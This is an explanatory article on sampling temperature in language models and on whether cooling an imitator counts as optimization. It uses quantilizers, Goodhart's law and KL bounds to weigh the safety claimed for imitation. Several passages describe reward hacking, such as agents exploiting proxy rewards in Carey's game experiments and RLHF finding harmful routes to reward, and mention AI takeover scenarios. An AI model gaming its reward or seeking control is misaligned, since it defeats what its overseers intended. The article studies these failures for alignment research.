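# Sampling temperature as a dial between imitation and optimization

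## Temperature, imitation and the safety claimed for copying people

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how a language model's probabilities turn into text. The model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one. At temperature one, the sampler follows these probabilities unchanged. Below one, it favours the most likely words, and close to zero it picks the top word almost every time. Developers have mostly used the setting to trade creativity against predictability. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes this practice but advises against it for Gemini 3.

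An imitator is a model that learns to predict, and so to reproduce, what people say or do. Several researchers think an imitator has a safety advantage over a system that pursues a goal, because a faithful copy of people does roughly what people do, and nobody has to write the goal down correctly. But the copy is faithful only at temperature one. At lower temperatures, the outputs shift towards those the model rates most likely, and people disagree about whether this makes the imitator less safe.

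### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The sampler draws one, say "all", and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and this repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

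Temperature acts inside this loop, between the model's probabilities and the draw. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x, a sampler at temperature T replaces it with

q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p(y)^(1/T) over all tokens y).

Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The soup was":

| Temperature | "good" | "cold" | "salty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
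| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the sampler squares the three probabilities (giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04) and divides each square by their sum, 0.38. "Good" starts out 2.5 times as likely as "salty" and becomes 6.25 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, where the exponent is 10, it is about 9,500 times as likely. The ranking never changes. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so samplers take the top token.

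At T = 1 the exponent is 1, so the model's probabilities don't change. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so sampling every token at T = 1 also produces each whole text as often as the model predicts. Whether people would write it that often depends on the training. In the imitation stage, a model scores better the more probability it gives to the token a person wrote, and it gets the best possible average score by matching how often people write each token in each context. Real models fall short of that, so sampling at T = 1 reproduces what the model has learned about people, including what it got wrong.

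### Greedy decoding, beam search and top-p

Greedy decoding, the zero-temperature limit of sampling, adds the most probable token at each step. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats it as maximizing the next token's score, with no added term to keep probability spread across tokens.

Greedy decoding can still miss the most likely text, called the mode. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three endings are equally likely. After B, one ending has probability 0.9 and another 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.2, but the mode starts with B and has probability 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and discards all but the most likely few. Keeping two is enough to find the mode here. A real model has too many possible texts to search them all for the mode,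 and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes beam search as the usual substitute, especially in tasks such as translation and summarization.

The same paper introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which removes less likely tokens, whereas temperature reweights all of them. The sampler keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales. With p = 0.75, it drops "salty" and gives "good" a probability of 62.5% and "cold" 37.5%. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) combines the two methods by applying temperature before the cut, so a threshold of 0.65 keeps "cold" at T = 1 but drops it at T = 0.5.

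"Lower temperature" can mean two things, and they give different results in the A-and-B example. Deployed systems use token-level temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately (sharpening is any change that moves probability towards outputs that are already likely under the model). At T = 0.5, a token-level sampler starts with A 69% of the time. Sequence-level temperature applies the same exponent to the probabilities of whole texts, and B then comes out slightly ahead, at 52%, because A's share is split among three less likely texts. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that the token-level version cannot account for how a choice now affects the likelihood of what follows. The sequence-level version can, but it requires a sum over every possible text, so in practice researchers can only approximate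 it.

### Likelihood as a stand-in for quality

Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to an output. Researchers usually report it as a logarithm because the product of several hundred small numbers is unwieldy. Cooling, beam search and top-p all tend to raise it. Raising likelihood to improve text assumes that more likely text is better, and Holtzman and colleagues identify this assumption as the basis of decoding by maximization. They found, however, that the most likely long texts are often repetitive and awkward. Under the assumption, likelihood is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they want.

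Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes it. For example, exam results track learning fairly well until a school focuses on raising them. One response is to optimize less. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes capping optimization according to how reliable the proxy is, using a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions.

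The likeliest answer may not be the best one, even for a model that makes no mistakes. In *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs*, Stewart (2016) imagines a person who is asked what day of the week it is many times over several months. The person knows 70% of the time, so each of the seven days makes up 10% of the answers, and "I don't know" makes up the other 30%. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will name the day 70% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5, each day falls to 6.25% and "I don't know" rises to 56.25%. The model now names the day less often than the person it copies, because the 70% is split among seven answers that are each less likely than "I don't know". If the training data had recorded only "I do know" and "I don't know", the same cooling would have raised "I do know" to 84.5%. The likeliest answer therefore depends partly on how finely the vocabulary divides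 the possibilities, which has nothing to do with the answer's quality.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far a cooled sampler has moved from the original. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. In the soup example, T = 0.5 lies 0.057 nats from the original and greedy decoding 0.69. Divergences add up along a text. If every choice in a 200-token reply looked like the soup example, the total at T = 0.5 would be about 11 nats, which means that the cooled sampler's replies would be, on a geometric average, some 90,000 times likelier with cooling than without it. KL divergence does not show whether the text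 has become better or worse.

### What copying people is supposed to guarantee

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, was asked by a reader of the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) about the argument that pure imitation is safer. Christiano replied that an imitator "won't deliberately produce actions" that the demonstrator wouldn't, whereas RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward. This claim allows for an imitator's blunders but excludes a search that finds an action no demonstrator would have chosen. Christiano does not put much weight on the argument, and writes in the post, with some uncertainty, that RLHF is probably no less safe than imitation when the models are equally useful.

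A commenter under Christiano's post attributed the safety to the model's accuracy instead. The commenter argued that ordinary events are mostly safe, so samples from an accurate model of the world should be mostly safe too, and that RLHF loses this property by distorting the model in ways that are hard to foresee. Christiano replied that it was unclear what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text. Lowering the temperature tilts the distribution towards likely words. If the safety comes from the distribution's accuracy, this is suspect, as any reshaping would be, but a mild tilt may be harmless if the safety comes from the absence of a search for reward.

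Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a piece from Christiano's AI control blog, gives a stronger form of the claim. An agent that does what it predicts its user would do "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plan to take over the world unless the user would. *Against mimicry* then argues that real systems cannot guarantee this. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can knock them over exactly as the person does. By KL divergence, the best imitation is a robot that knocks them over every time. Its divergence from the person is 3 nats, while the divergence for stacking them slowly is infinite, because the person never does that. The safety of an inexact copy therefore depends on how it approximates the person.

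Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the claim only for the largest harms. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Most of the objections they rebut involve a subroutine inside the model taking control of its output, which is a separate problem from the effects of sampling.

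These statements combine two claims. The first is that an imitator does no worse than people on average. If it takes every action exactly as often as people do, the average of any quantity is the same for both, including harms nobody has thought to measure. It also lies and makes mistakes as often as they do. The second claim is that an imitator does only the kinds of things that people do. Cohen and Hutter need only the second claim, while the commenter's argument from ordinary events relies on the first.

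In Stewart's example, cooling breaks the promise about averages, since the share of useful answers drops from 70% to under 44%. Every reply is still one that the person gives, because zero raised to any positive power is zero, so no temperature can add a reply to the repertoire. But over a longer stretch, these ordinary replies can form a pattern that the person would almost never show. Near T = 0 the model answers "I don't know" every day. A person who says it 30% of the time, independently each day, would do so for thirty days running with a probability of about 2 in 10 quadrillion.

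*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) states the second promise for whole sequences of events, the form needed to catch such patterns. Its theorem applies to an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each available action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem puts an upper bound on its probability under the imitator. The requests for help also rapidly become rare. The theorem does not cover a cooled sampler, because cooling gives the most likely actions more probability than the demonstrator does.

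There are three views on whether an imitator sampled below temperature one keeps the safety claimed for copying people. The first is that lowering the temperature optimizes for the model's own likelihood and so forfeits that safety. The second is that it removes human error and can make the imitator safer than the people it copies. The third is that the optimization worth worrying about comes from other sources, such as training that rewards a model for results.

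## The case that lowering temperature is optimization

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often reward high-scoring outputs and penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Sampling at a lower temperature gives the same distribution that this training would produce if the score were the model's own log-likelihood. The argument that lowering the temperature forfeits the safety of imitation rests on this equivalence, and on the premises that log-likelihood is only a proxy for what people do or want and that proxies fail when optimized hard.

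No single text seems to make the whole argument. The identity appears in recent work on improving models' reasoning, the idea of likelihood as a proxy appears in older work on text quality, and the account of how proxies fail appears in writing on AI alignment. A forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, makes a related suggestion, which is to build a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. The conclusion about safety is an inference from these pieces.

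### From a reward to a temperature

Let p be the model's distribution over whole outputs, and let q be any distribution that a sampler might use instead. Score q by how likely its outputs are under the model, minus b points for every nat of KL divergence from p:

J(q) = average of log p(x) − b × KL(q, p)

The average runs over outputs x drawn from q. The KL divergence is an average over the same draws, of log q(x) − log p(x), so the two terms combine:

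J(q) = average of [(1 + b) log p(x) − b log q(x)]

Taking out a factor of −b gives

J(q) = −b × average of [log q(x) − (1 + 1/b) log p(x)]

The last term is the logarithm of p(x)^(1+1/b). These powers don't sum to one, so divide each of them by their total, Z, and call the resulting distribution r. The score becomes

J(q) = −b × KL(q, r) + b log Z

Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals r and positive otherwise. So the best q is r, which is proportional to p^(1+1/b). Sequence-level temperature raises p to the power 1/T, and the two exponents are equal when b = T/(1 − T).

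At T = 1, the penalty weight b is infinite, so the best distribution is the model's own and there is no push towards likely outputs. At T = 0.5, b is 1, and a nat of divergence from the model counts as much as a nat of likelihood. At T = 0.1, b is about 0.11. As T approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the best distribution puts all its probability on the mode.

We can check this with the soup example by treating each of the three words as a whole output. With b = 1, plain sampling scores −1.030. Greedy decoding scores −1.386, because the penalty for moving 0.69 nats away from plain sampling is larger than the gain in log-likelihood. Sampling at T = 0.5 scores −0.968, and no other distribution over the three words scores higher.

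*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the identity in this form. Talwar and colleagues obtain it with a reward of b(1/T − 1) times the log-likelihood, where b cancels and so can be chosen freely. They then ran the reinforcement learning and show, for one model and one mathematics problem, that the trained model's samples became more likely under the original model as the target exponent rose, as the identity predicts.

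Dividing the score by 1 + b gives an equivalent version that avoids the infinite b. The new score is the average log-likelihood plus T times the entropy of q, which measures how varied the outputs are. Temperature is then the weight on variety. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) similarly proves that, among all distributions with a given entropy, a tempered version of the model has the highest average log-likelihood.

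RLHF commonly uses the same objective, with a reward learned from human ratings in place of the log-likelihood. Someone who thinks RLHF loses the safety of imitation because it optimizes a reward therefore needs a reason to treat lowering the temperature differently. One possible reason is that log-likelihood is a much safer reward to optimize, since it is high only for outputs that are already likely under the model.

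The identity also describes only the result of cooling, not the process that produced it. A sampler at T = 0.5 squares the model's probabilities and rescales them, without searching for anything. And almost any change to a distribution is optimal for some reward. Given a new distribution q that uses only outputs the model can already produce, the reward b × log(q(x)/p(x)) makes q the best choice. So showing that cooling maximizes some reward proves little. The argument has force because the reward here is a simple quantity that researchers have long used as a proxy for quality.

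### Likelihood as a stand-in for human judgment

Zhang and colleagues make this use of likelihood explicit. They want a sampler that produces text people rate highly while keeping some variety, so their objective is the average human rating plus a bonus for entropy. Because people can't rate every possible text, Zhang and colleagues replace the rating with the model's log-likelihood, which leads them to sequence-level temperature.

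In their tests, ratings rose with likelihood and then fell, a pattern they named the likelihood trap. Since likelihood is a good proxy only up to that turning point, their sampler discards any text whose likelihood exceeds a cutoff near it. The cutoff is useful because, by the identity, temperature alone rewards extra likelihood at the same rate everywhere, including where ratings are falling.

Lowering the temperature slightly improves a sampler's average output if likelier outputs tend to be better at the current temperature, and harms it if they tend to be worse. Tomihari and Sato show that, for any measure of quality, the average over the sampler's outputs changes as the exponent 1/T rises, at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-likelihood among outputs at the current temperature.

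*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers are simply right or wrong, lowering the temperature a little further raises accuracy if right answers have a higher average log-likelihood than wrong ones at the current temperature. Near T = 0, the averages depend only on the most likely right answer and the most likely wrong one. The comparison can come out differently there than at higher temperatures, so cooling may help at first and then do harm, or the reverse.

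Suppose a question has two right answers with a probability of 30% each, one popular mistake at 32%, and eight rare blunders at 1% each. Sampling at T = 1 is right 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 this rises to 63.6%, because the lower temperature almost eliminates the blunders. At T = 0.1 accuracy falls to 51.2%, and near zero the sampler makes the popular mistake every time. The model's probability is a good proxy for correctness when ruling out rare blunders, but it is misleading when choosing among the leading answers. Someone who tested only T = 1 and T = 0.5 would conclude that lowering the temperature helps and miss the decline at lower settings.

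### How cooling selects the model's errors

Human ratings are one standard. For the safety of imitation, the standard is what people would do. Let h(x) be the probability that people produce the output x. The model's log-likelihood is then

log p(x) = log h(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the model's error, positive when the model overestimates how often people produce x. Cooling cannot tell the two parts apart. It multiplies their sum by 1/T, so it favours an output that the model overestimates just as it favours one that people really do produce often.

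Suppose people give two replies equally often, but the model assigns the first twice the probability of the second. The sampler's preference for the first reply comes entirely from this error, and the preference grows as the temperature falls. The ratio of first replies to second is 2 to 1 at T = 1, 4 to 1 at T = 0.5, and 1,024 to 1 at T = 0.1.

Replacing quality with e(x) in the covariance result gives the general rule. If the errors are unrelated to how common an output is among people, cooling raises the average error at a rate equal to the variance of the errors. The sampler then produces outputs that the model overestimates by more, on average.

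Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of the law. In their simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. Choosing cases where the proxy is high also selects for high noise, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy. They consider this form unavoidable for any inexact measure.

It can also be mild. Suppose that, among the outputs of plain sampling, log h and the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and that the errors have a quarter of the variance of log h. Then a fifth of any gain in log-likelihood is error, and the other four-fifths is a real move towards outputs that are common among people, which doesn't reverse as log-likelihood rises.

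*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar contrast in a model where the proxy equals the goal plus an error. The effect is very weak if the errors are normally distributed. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. The proxy and the goal then become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases, so pushing the proxy higher there makes things worse.

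The harm from lowering the temperature therefore depends more on the model's largest overestimates than on its typical ones. The repetitive texts that Holtzman and colleagues found at the top of the likelihood ranking are a plausible example of large overestimates, since people seldom write a sentence over and over.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* describes the same selection in an agent that chooses among policies. An agent that takes the policy with the highest estimated value is in effect looking for the one whose value it overestimates most, and choosing with some randomness reduces this problem. Sampling between T = 0 and T = 1 keeps some randomness, so by this reasoning lowering the temperature moderately is much less worrying than greedy decoding.

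### When the likeliest output is unlike anything people do

Even a model with no errors can go wrong when its temperature is lowered. Suppose a person makes 100 independent choices and picks the more common option 60% of the time. The most likely sequence is 100 common choices. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 common choices and 40 uncommon ones. But more than 10^28 sequences have that 60/40 split, so the person will nearly always make about 60 common choices and almost never 100.

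| Temperature | Common choices expected out of 100 | Chance that a person makes at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 69 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 84 | about 2 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 98 | less than 1 in a billion billion |
| near 0 | 100 | less than 1 in 10 billion trillion |

At T = 0.5, the cooled sampler's behaviour looks like that of a slightly unusual person. By T = 0.25, almost nobody behaves the way it does overall, although each individual choice is an ordinary one.

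This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Here the proxy is likelihood and the goal is to behave as people typically do. As the number of common choices in a sequence rises from 40 to 60, the sequence becomes both likelier and more typical. Above 60, it keeps getting likelier but becomes less typical. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard produces atypical ones.

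Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways of reaching such a region. In one, the measure is an approximation fitted to ordinary cases, and it becomes less accurate outside them. In the other, the world itself works differently in that region. The first is an additional worry for a real imitator, because its training data contain few sequences with 100 identical choices and it has to extrapolate to estimate them. The law's two remaining forms don't fit cooling well, because one involves intervening on the causes of the proxy or the goal and the other requires a second agent with different aims.

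An atypical output may be better or worse than a typical one. On an exam where the common answer to each question is the right one, the cooled copy gets all 100 questions right. But if it copies a customs officer who opens 40% of parcels, then near T = 0 it opens none, and a smuggler who notices this can send anything. In both cases, the same mathematics shows that the cooled copy no longer behaves as people do, as it was supposed to, but it doesn't show that harm follows.

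Length causes a more extreme failure. The probability of a text is a product of numbers no greater than one, so adding a token can never raise it. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to ending its reply at once. A 200-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 6 in 10^61, so the empty reply is far more likely. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) identifies this preference for short outputs as the reason the optimal distribution under a likelihood reward is bad. In the paper's experiments, the training reward kept rising as replies got shorter, while accuracy rose and then fell sharply.

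### Deployed systems cool tokens

The derivation above concerns sequence-level temperature, but deployed systems use token-level temperature. Karan and Du (*Reasoning with Sampling*, 2025) call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent. If the two differ, the claim that lowering the temperature in a real system maximizes the likelihood of its output under a KL penalty is false as stated.

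Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gap with an example. A text begins with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, the two possible endings give complete texts with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. After B, each ending gives a text with a probability of 0.25.

| Text | Model | Sequence-level, T = 0.5 | Token-level, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| A, second ending | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.471 |
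| B, first ending | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.250 |
| B, second ending | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.250 |
| **All texts starting with A** | **0.500** | **0.576** | **0.500** |
| **All texts starting with B** | **0.500** | **0.424** | **0.500** |

Sequence-level temperature favours A because A can lead to the most likely text. In token-level sampling, the first step is a tie, which no temperature can break. Zhang and colleagues point out that the mismatch remains even if the sampler can use a different temperature at each step.

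Token-level cooling doesn't account for what could follow each token. Talwar and colleagues use a formula in which the sequence-level probability of a token is its cooled token-level probability multiplied by a factor for its possible continuations, and then rescaled. At T = 0.5, this factor is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible continuations. It is 0.68 for A and 0.5 for B, and their ratio, 1.36, is also the ratio of 0.576 to 0.424. Tomihari and Sato prove a general version, in which the gap between the two methods depends on how spread out each token's continuations are.

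In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call the token-level method myopic. It can favour some outputs over others even when all are equally likely. In their example, a model assigns equal probability to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". Sequence-level cooling leaves each at one third. Token-level cooling favours "tap" only because two of the three answers happen to begin with that word. At T = 0.5, the first word is "tap" 80% of the time, and the probability of "close door" falls to 20%.

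Token-level cooling can even lower the average log-likelihood of the whole text. In the earlier example where greedy decoding missed the mode, it always produced a text with probability 0.2, or a log-likelihood of −1.61. Plain sampling from the same model averages −1.46.

In practice, token-level cooling usually does raise likelihood. Tomihari and Sato sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. The average log-likelihood per token was −0.316 with plain sampling and −0.061 with a token-level temperature of 0.25. An approximate sequence-level method with the same exponent reached −0.077, slightly lower than token-level cooling. But because this measure averages over tokens, it doesn't reflect the advantage shorter solutions have in total likelihood.

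The token-level sampler also has its own exact objective. By the earlier reward formula, it is the log-likelihood plus a bonus at each step that is larger when the next-token probabilities are more spread out. At T = 0.5, the bonus is minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities. At the second step in Zhang and colleagues' example, it is 0.39 after A and 0.69 after B, which exactly cancels the sequence-level preference for A. A deployed sampler therefore still optimizes likelihood, but its objective also favors passing through points where the next token is uncertain.

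That bonus may do some good. Zhang and colleagues paired texts sampled at a token-level temperature of 0.7 with plain samples of equal total likelihood, and raters clearly preferred the cooled texts. Token-level cooling must therefore favour something people like that total likelihood does not measure.

Much of the argument still holds against the objection, in a weaker form. The identity holds exactly for each next-token choice, with the same b, so every step is a small optimization of the model's likelihood. Cooling also still selects for the model's errors, one token at a time. If the model overestimates a word's probability by a factor of two relative to the alternatives, token-level cooling to T = 0.5 turns this into a factor of four. The example of 100 choices is unaffected. Those choices are independent, so there is no lookahead factor to leave out, and both kinds of temperature give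 the same numbers.

The empty reply does not carry over to token-level cooling. If the first token has a clear favourite, cooling makes a 1% chance of stopping immediately even smaller. Token-level cooling also gives no step extra weight for where it leads, which weakens the argument more. A sequence-level sampler does favour early steps that lead to likely endings, so it behaves a little like a planner whose goal is likelihood. Token-level cooling departs from human behaviour through many separate choices, each shifted towards the tokens that were already most likely.

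## How much of the quantilizer guarantee survives below temperature one

Cooling may optimize too weakly to do much harm, and the quantilizer offers a way to measure this. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action that scores highest on its proxy. There is a provable limit on how much more harm a quantilizer can do than the ordinary behaviour it starts from, and the same proof gives a limit for a cooled sampler. The cooled sampler's limit is small for a single choice but enormous for a long series of choices.

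### The 1/q bound

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary, trusted actions, ranks them by a proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose a courier takes the main road on 50% of trips, side streets on 30%, the motorway on 15% and a shortcut across a school playground on 5%. If the proxy is speed, the playground ranks first, followed by the motorway, the side streets and the main road. An agent that maximizes speed crosses the playground every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 crosses it half the time and otherwise takes the motorway. With q = 0.5, it crosses the playground on 10% of trips, takes the motorway on 30% and uses side streets on 60%.

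To find these numbers, let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and go down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to at least q. Every action above the stopping point gets probability D(a)/q. The action at the stopping point gets whatever remains, and everything below it gets zero. The remainder is at most D(a)/q, because the actions down to and including that one have a total base probability of at least q. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

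Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

The density ratio is how many times more often a sampler chooses an action than the base distribution does, so a quantilizer's density ratio never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy does not measure, such as the danger to children in the playground. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

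average hidden cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost under D.

MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced Taylor's work, puts this limit at ten times the base cost for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. If all the danger lies in the playground, the courier's quantilizer reaches the first limit exactly, because it crosses the playground ten times as often as the courier does. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost scores higher on the proxy. When each action's probability is capped at D(a)/q, the best strategy is to give the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

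The proof uses only the quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, so it covers any sampler. If a sampler's largest density ratio is R, its average hidden cost is at most R times the base cost. It can reach that bound if all the cost lies on the action with the largest ratio. With the model's distribution as the base, an imitator sampling at temperature one draws from the whole base distribution, so it is a quantilizer with q = 1 and R = 1.

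### Hidden benefits

Ordinary behaviour may also bring benefits that the proxy does not measure, and a sampler that departs from ordinary behaviour may lose them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows for this possibility by splitting performance into the proxy reward and a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The hidden reward is known only to average at least −k over people's demonstrations. Carey then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance, which depends on which hidden rewards are possible.

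If no action has a hidden reward above some limit c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. A q-quantilizer's average hidden reward is at least

−k/q − (1/q − 1)c.

With c = 0 this is Taylor's bound. The second term covers benefits that the quantilizer may give up. For example, suppose half of what people do has a hidden reward of 10 and the other half has −12, for an average of −1. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the second half, and its average would be −12. (Imitation is the quantilizer with q = 1, and it can still be the best choice if a smaller q gains little proxy reward.)

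If instead no action has a hidden reward below −c, quantilizing can't improve on the better of two simpler guarantees. Maximizing the proxy loses at most c in hidden reward, and imitating loses at most k on average. Carey proves that any other strategy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of these two.

If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. In the soup example, suppose the hidden reward is −2α for "good" (50% at T = 1), 5α for "salty" (20%) and zero for "cold". The average is zero at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 it falls to −0.79α because "good" becomes more common and "salty" rarer. The loss can be arbitrarily large because α can be. The same construction works against every strategy that differs from the base distribution, because such a strategy must choose some action more often and another less often.

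Losing rare benefits is a realistic worry. Suppose a doctor orders an unusual test for one patient in 100, and the test saves lives. An imitator that has learned this rate, but not how to tell which patients need the test, orders it for about one patient in 9,800 at T = 0.5.

Limiting the spread of the hidden reward restores a guarantee, and is much more realistic than assuming the reward is unlimited. If the hidden reward has standard deviation s among plain samples, switching to another sampler lowers its average by at most s times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average, over plain samples, of the squared difference between the density ratio and one. In the soup example at T = 0.5, the loss is at most a third of a standard deviation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same divergence as a penalty when training an agent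 on a proxy, and prove that the proxy reward minus the penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, each with a proxy reward that an agent can exploit. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points. People played 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball as demonstrations. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction.

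The agents trained only on the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than these agents in each game.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the one with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed the imitator, but those with larger q did not improve on it much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory predicted the best results in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three where the hidden reward has an upper limit.

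Carey mentions two errors that could explain the gap between theory and practice. The quantilizers learned from a sample of runs instead of the full distribution, and the networks copied the selected runs imperfectly. Lowering the temperature introduces neither error, because the sampler has the model's exact probabilities and reweights them exactly. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about temperature, though they show that a bound on harm doesn't rule out doing worse than the human demonstrators.

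### The density ratio of a cooled sampler

For the bound on a cooled imitator, the base distribution is the model's own distribution p. Dividing the cooled probability of action x by p(x) gives its density ratio:

p(x)^(1/T − 1) ÷ (the sum of p(y)^(1/T) over all actions y).

Below T = 1 the exponent on top is positive, so the ratio is largest for the mode. Writing pmax for the mode's probability, the largest ratio is

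R = 1 ÷ (pmax × the sum of (p(y)/pmax)^(1/T) over all actions y).

At T = 1 the sum equals 1/pmax, so R = 1. As the temperature falls, the exponent 1/T grows, so every fraction below one in the sum shrinks and R rises. As T approaches 0, only the mode's term is left and R approaches 1/pmax. If m actions tie for the top, the limit is 1/(m × pmax). A cooled sampler therefore has the same worst case as a quantilizer with q = 1/R, which lies between pmax and 1.

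The following example is the author's calculation. An imitator that advises farmers on what to plant recommends wheat 60% of the time, barley 25%, oats 14.9%, and an invasive grass that ruins neighbouring fields 0.1%.

| Advice | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Density ratio at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 60% | 80.95% | 1.35 |
| Barley | 25% | 14.05% | 0.56 |
| Oats | 14.9% | 4.99% | 0.34 |
| Invasive grass | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.002 |

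If all the hidden cost lies in the grass, cooling to T = 0.5 divides the expected cost by about 445. If it all lies in wheat, cooling raises the expected cost by 35%, which is the worst case. In general, cooling multiplies the expected cost by the average of the density ratios, weighted by each crop's share of that cost at T = 1. The expected cost rises only if wheat's share is more than 56% when the rest comes from barley, or more than 74% when the rest comes from the grass.

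Near T = 0, the worst case is a density ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Optimizing another proxy can be much worse. An agent that maximizes a reward for which the grass ranks first recommends it every time, giving a density ratio of 1,000. Among samplers that always pick a single action, one that picks the mode has the smallest possible ratio, because no action has a higher original probability. The bound is weaker when the model is unsure. If the most likely of thousands of possible tokens has a probability of 1%, greedy decoding chooses it 100 times as often as sampling at T = 1 does.

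Cooling is the best way to raise likelihood under a KL penalty, but a quantilizer does better when the limit is on the density ratio. A quantilizer that ranks the four crops by likelihood and has the same worst-case ratio as the cooled sampler, 1.35, recommends wheat 81% of the time and barley the other 19%. Its average log-likelihood is −0.68, compared with −0.70 for the cooled sampler and −0.94 for plain sampling.

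Not every use of temperature has a bound like this. In a softmax agent, temperature applies to estimated rewards, and every action starts with equal weight. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where one action leads to a good outcome and many others lead to a bad outcome whose reward wrongly looks slightly higher. At any temperature, a softmax agent nearly always ends up with the bad outcome because so many actions lead to it. A quantilizer that picks among outcomes instead of actions reaches the good one half the time.

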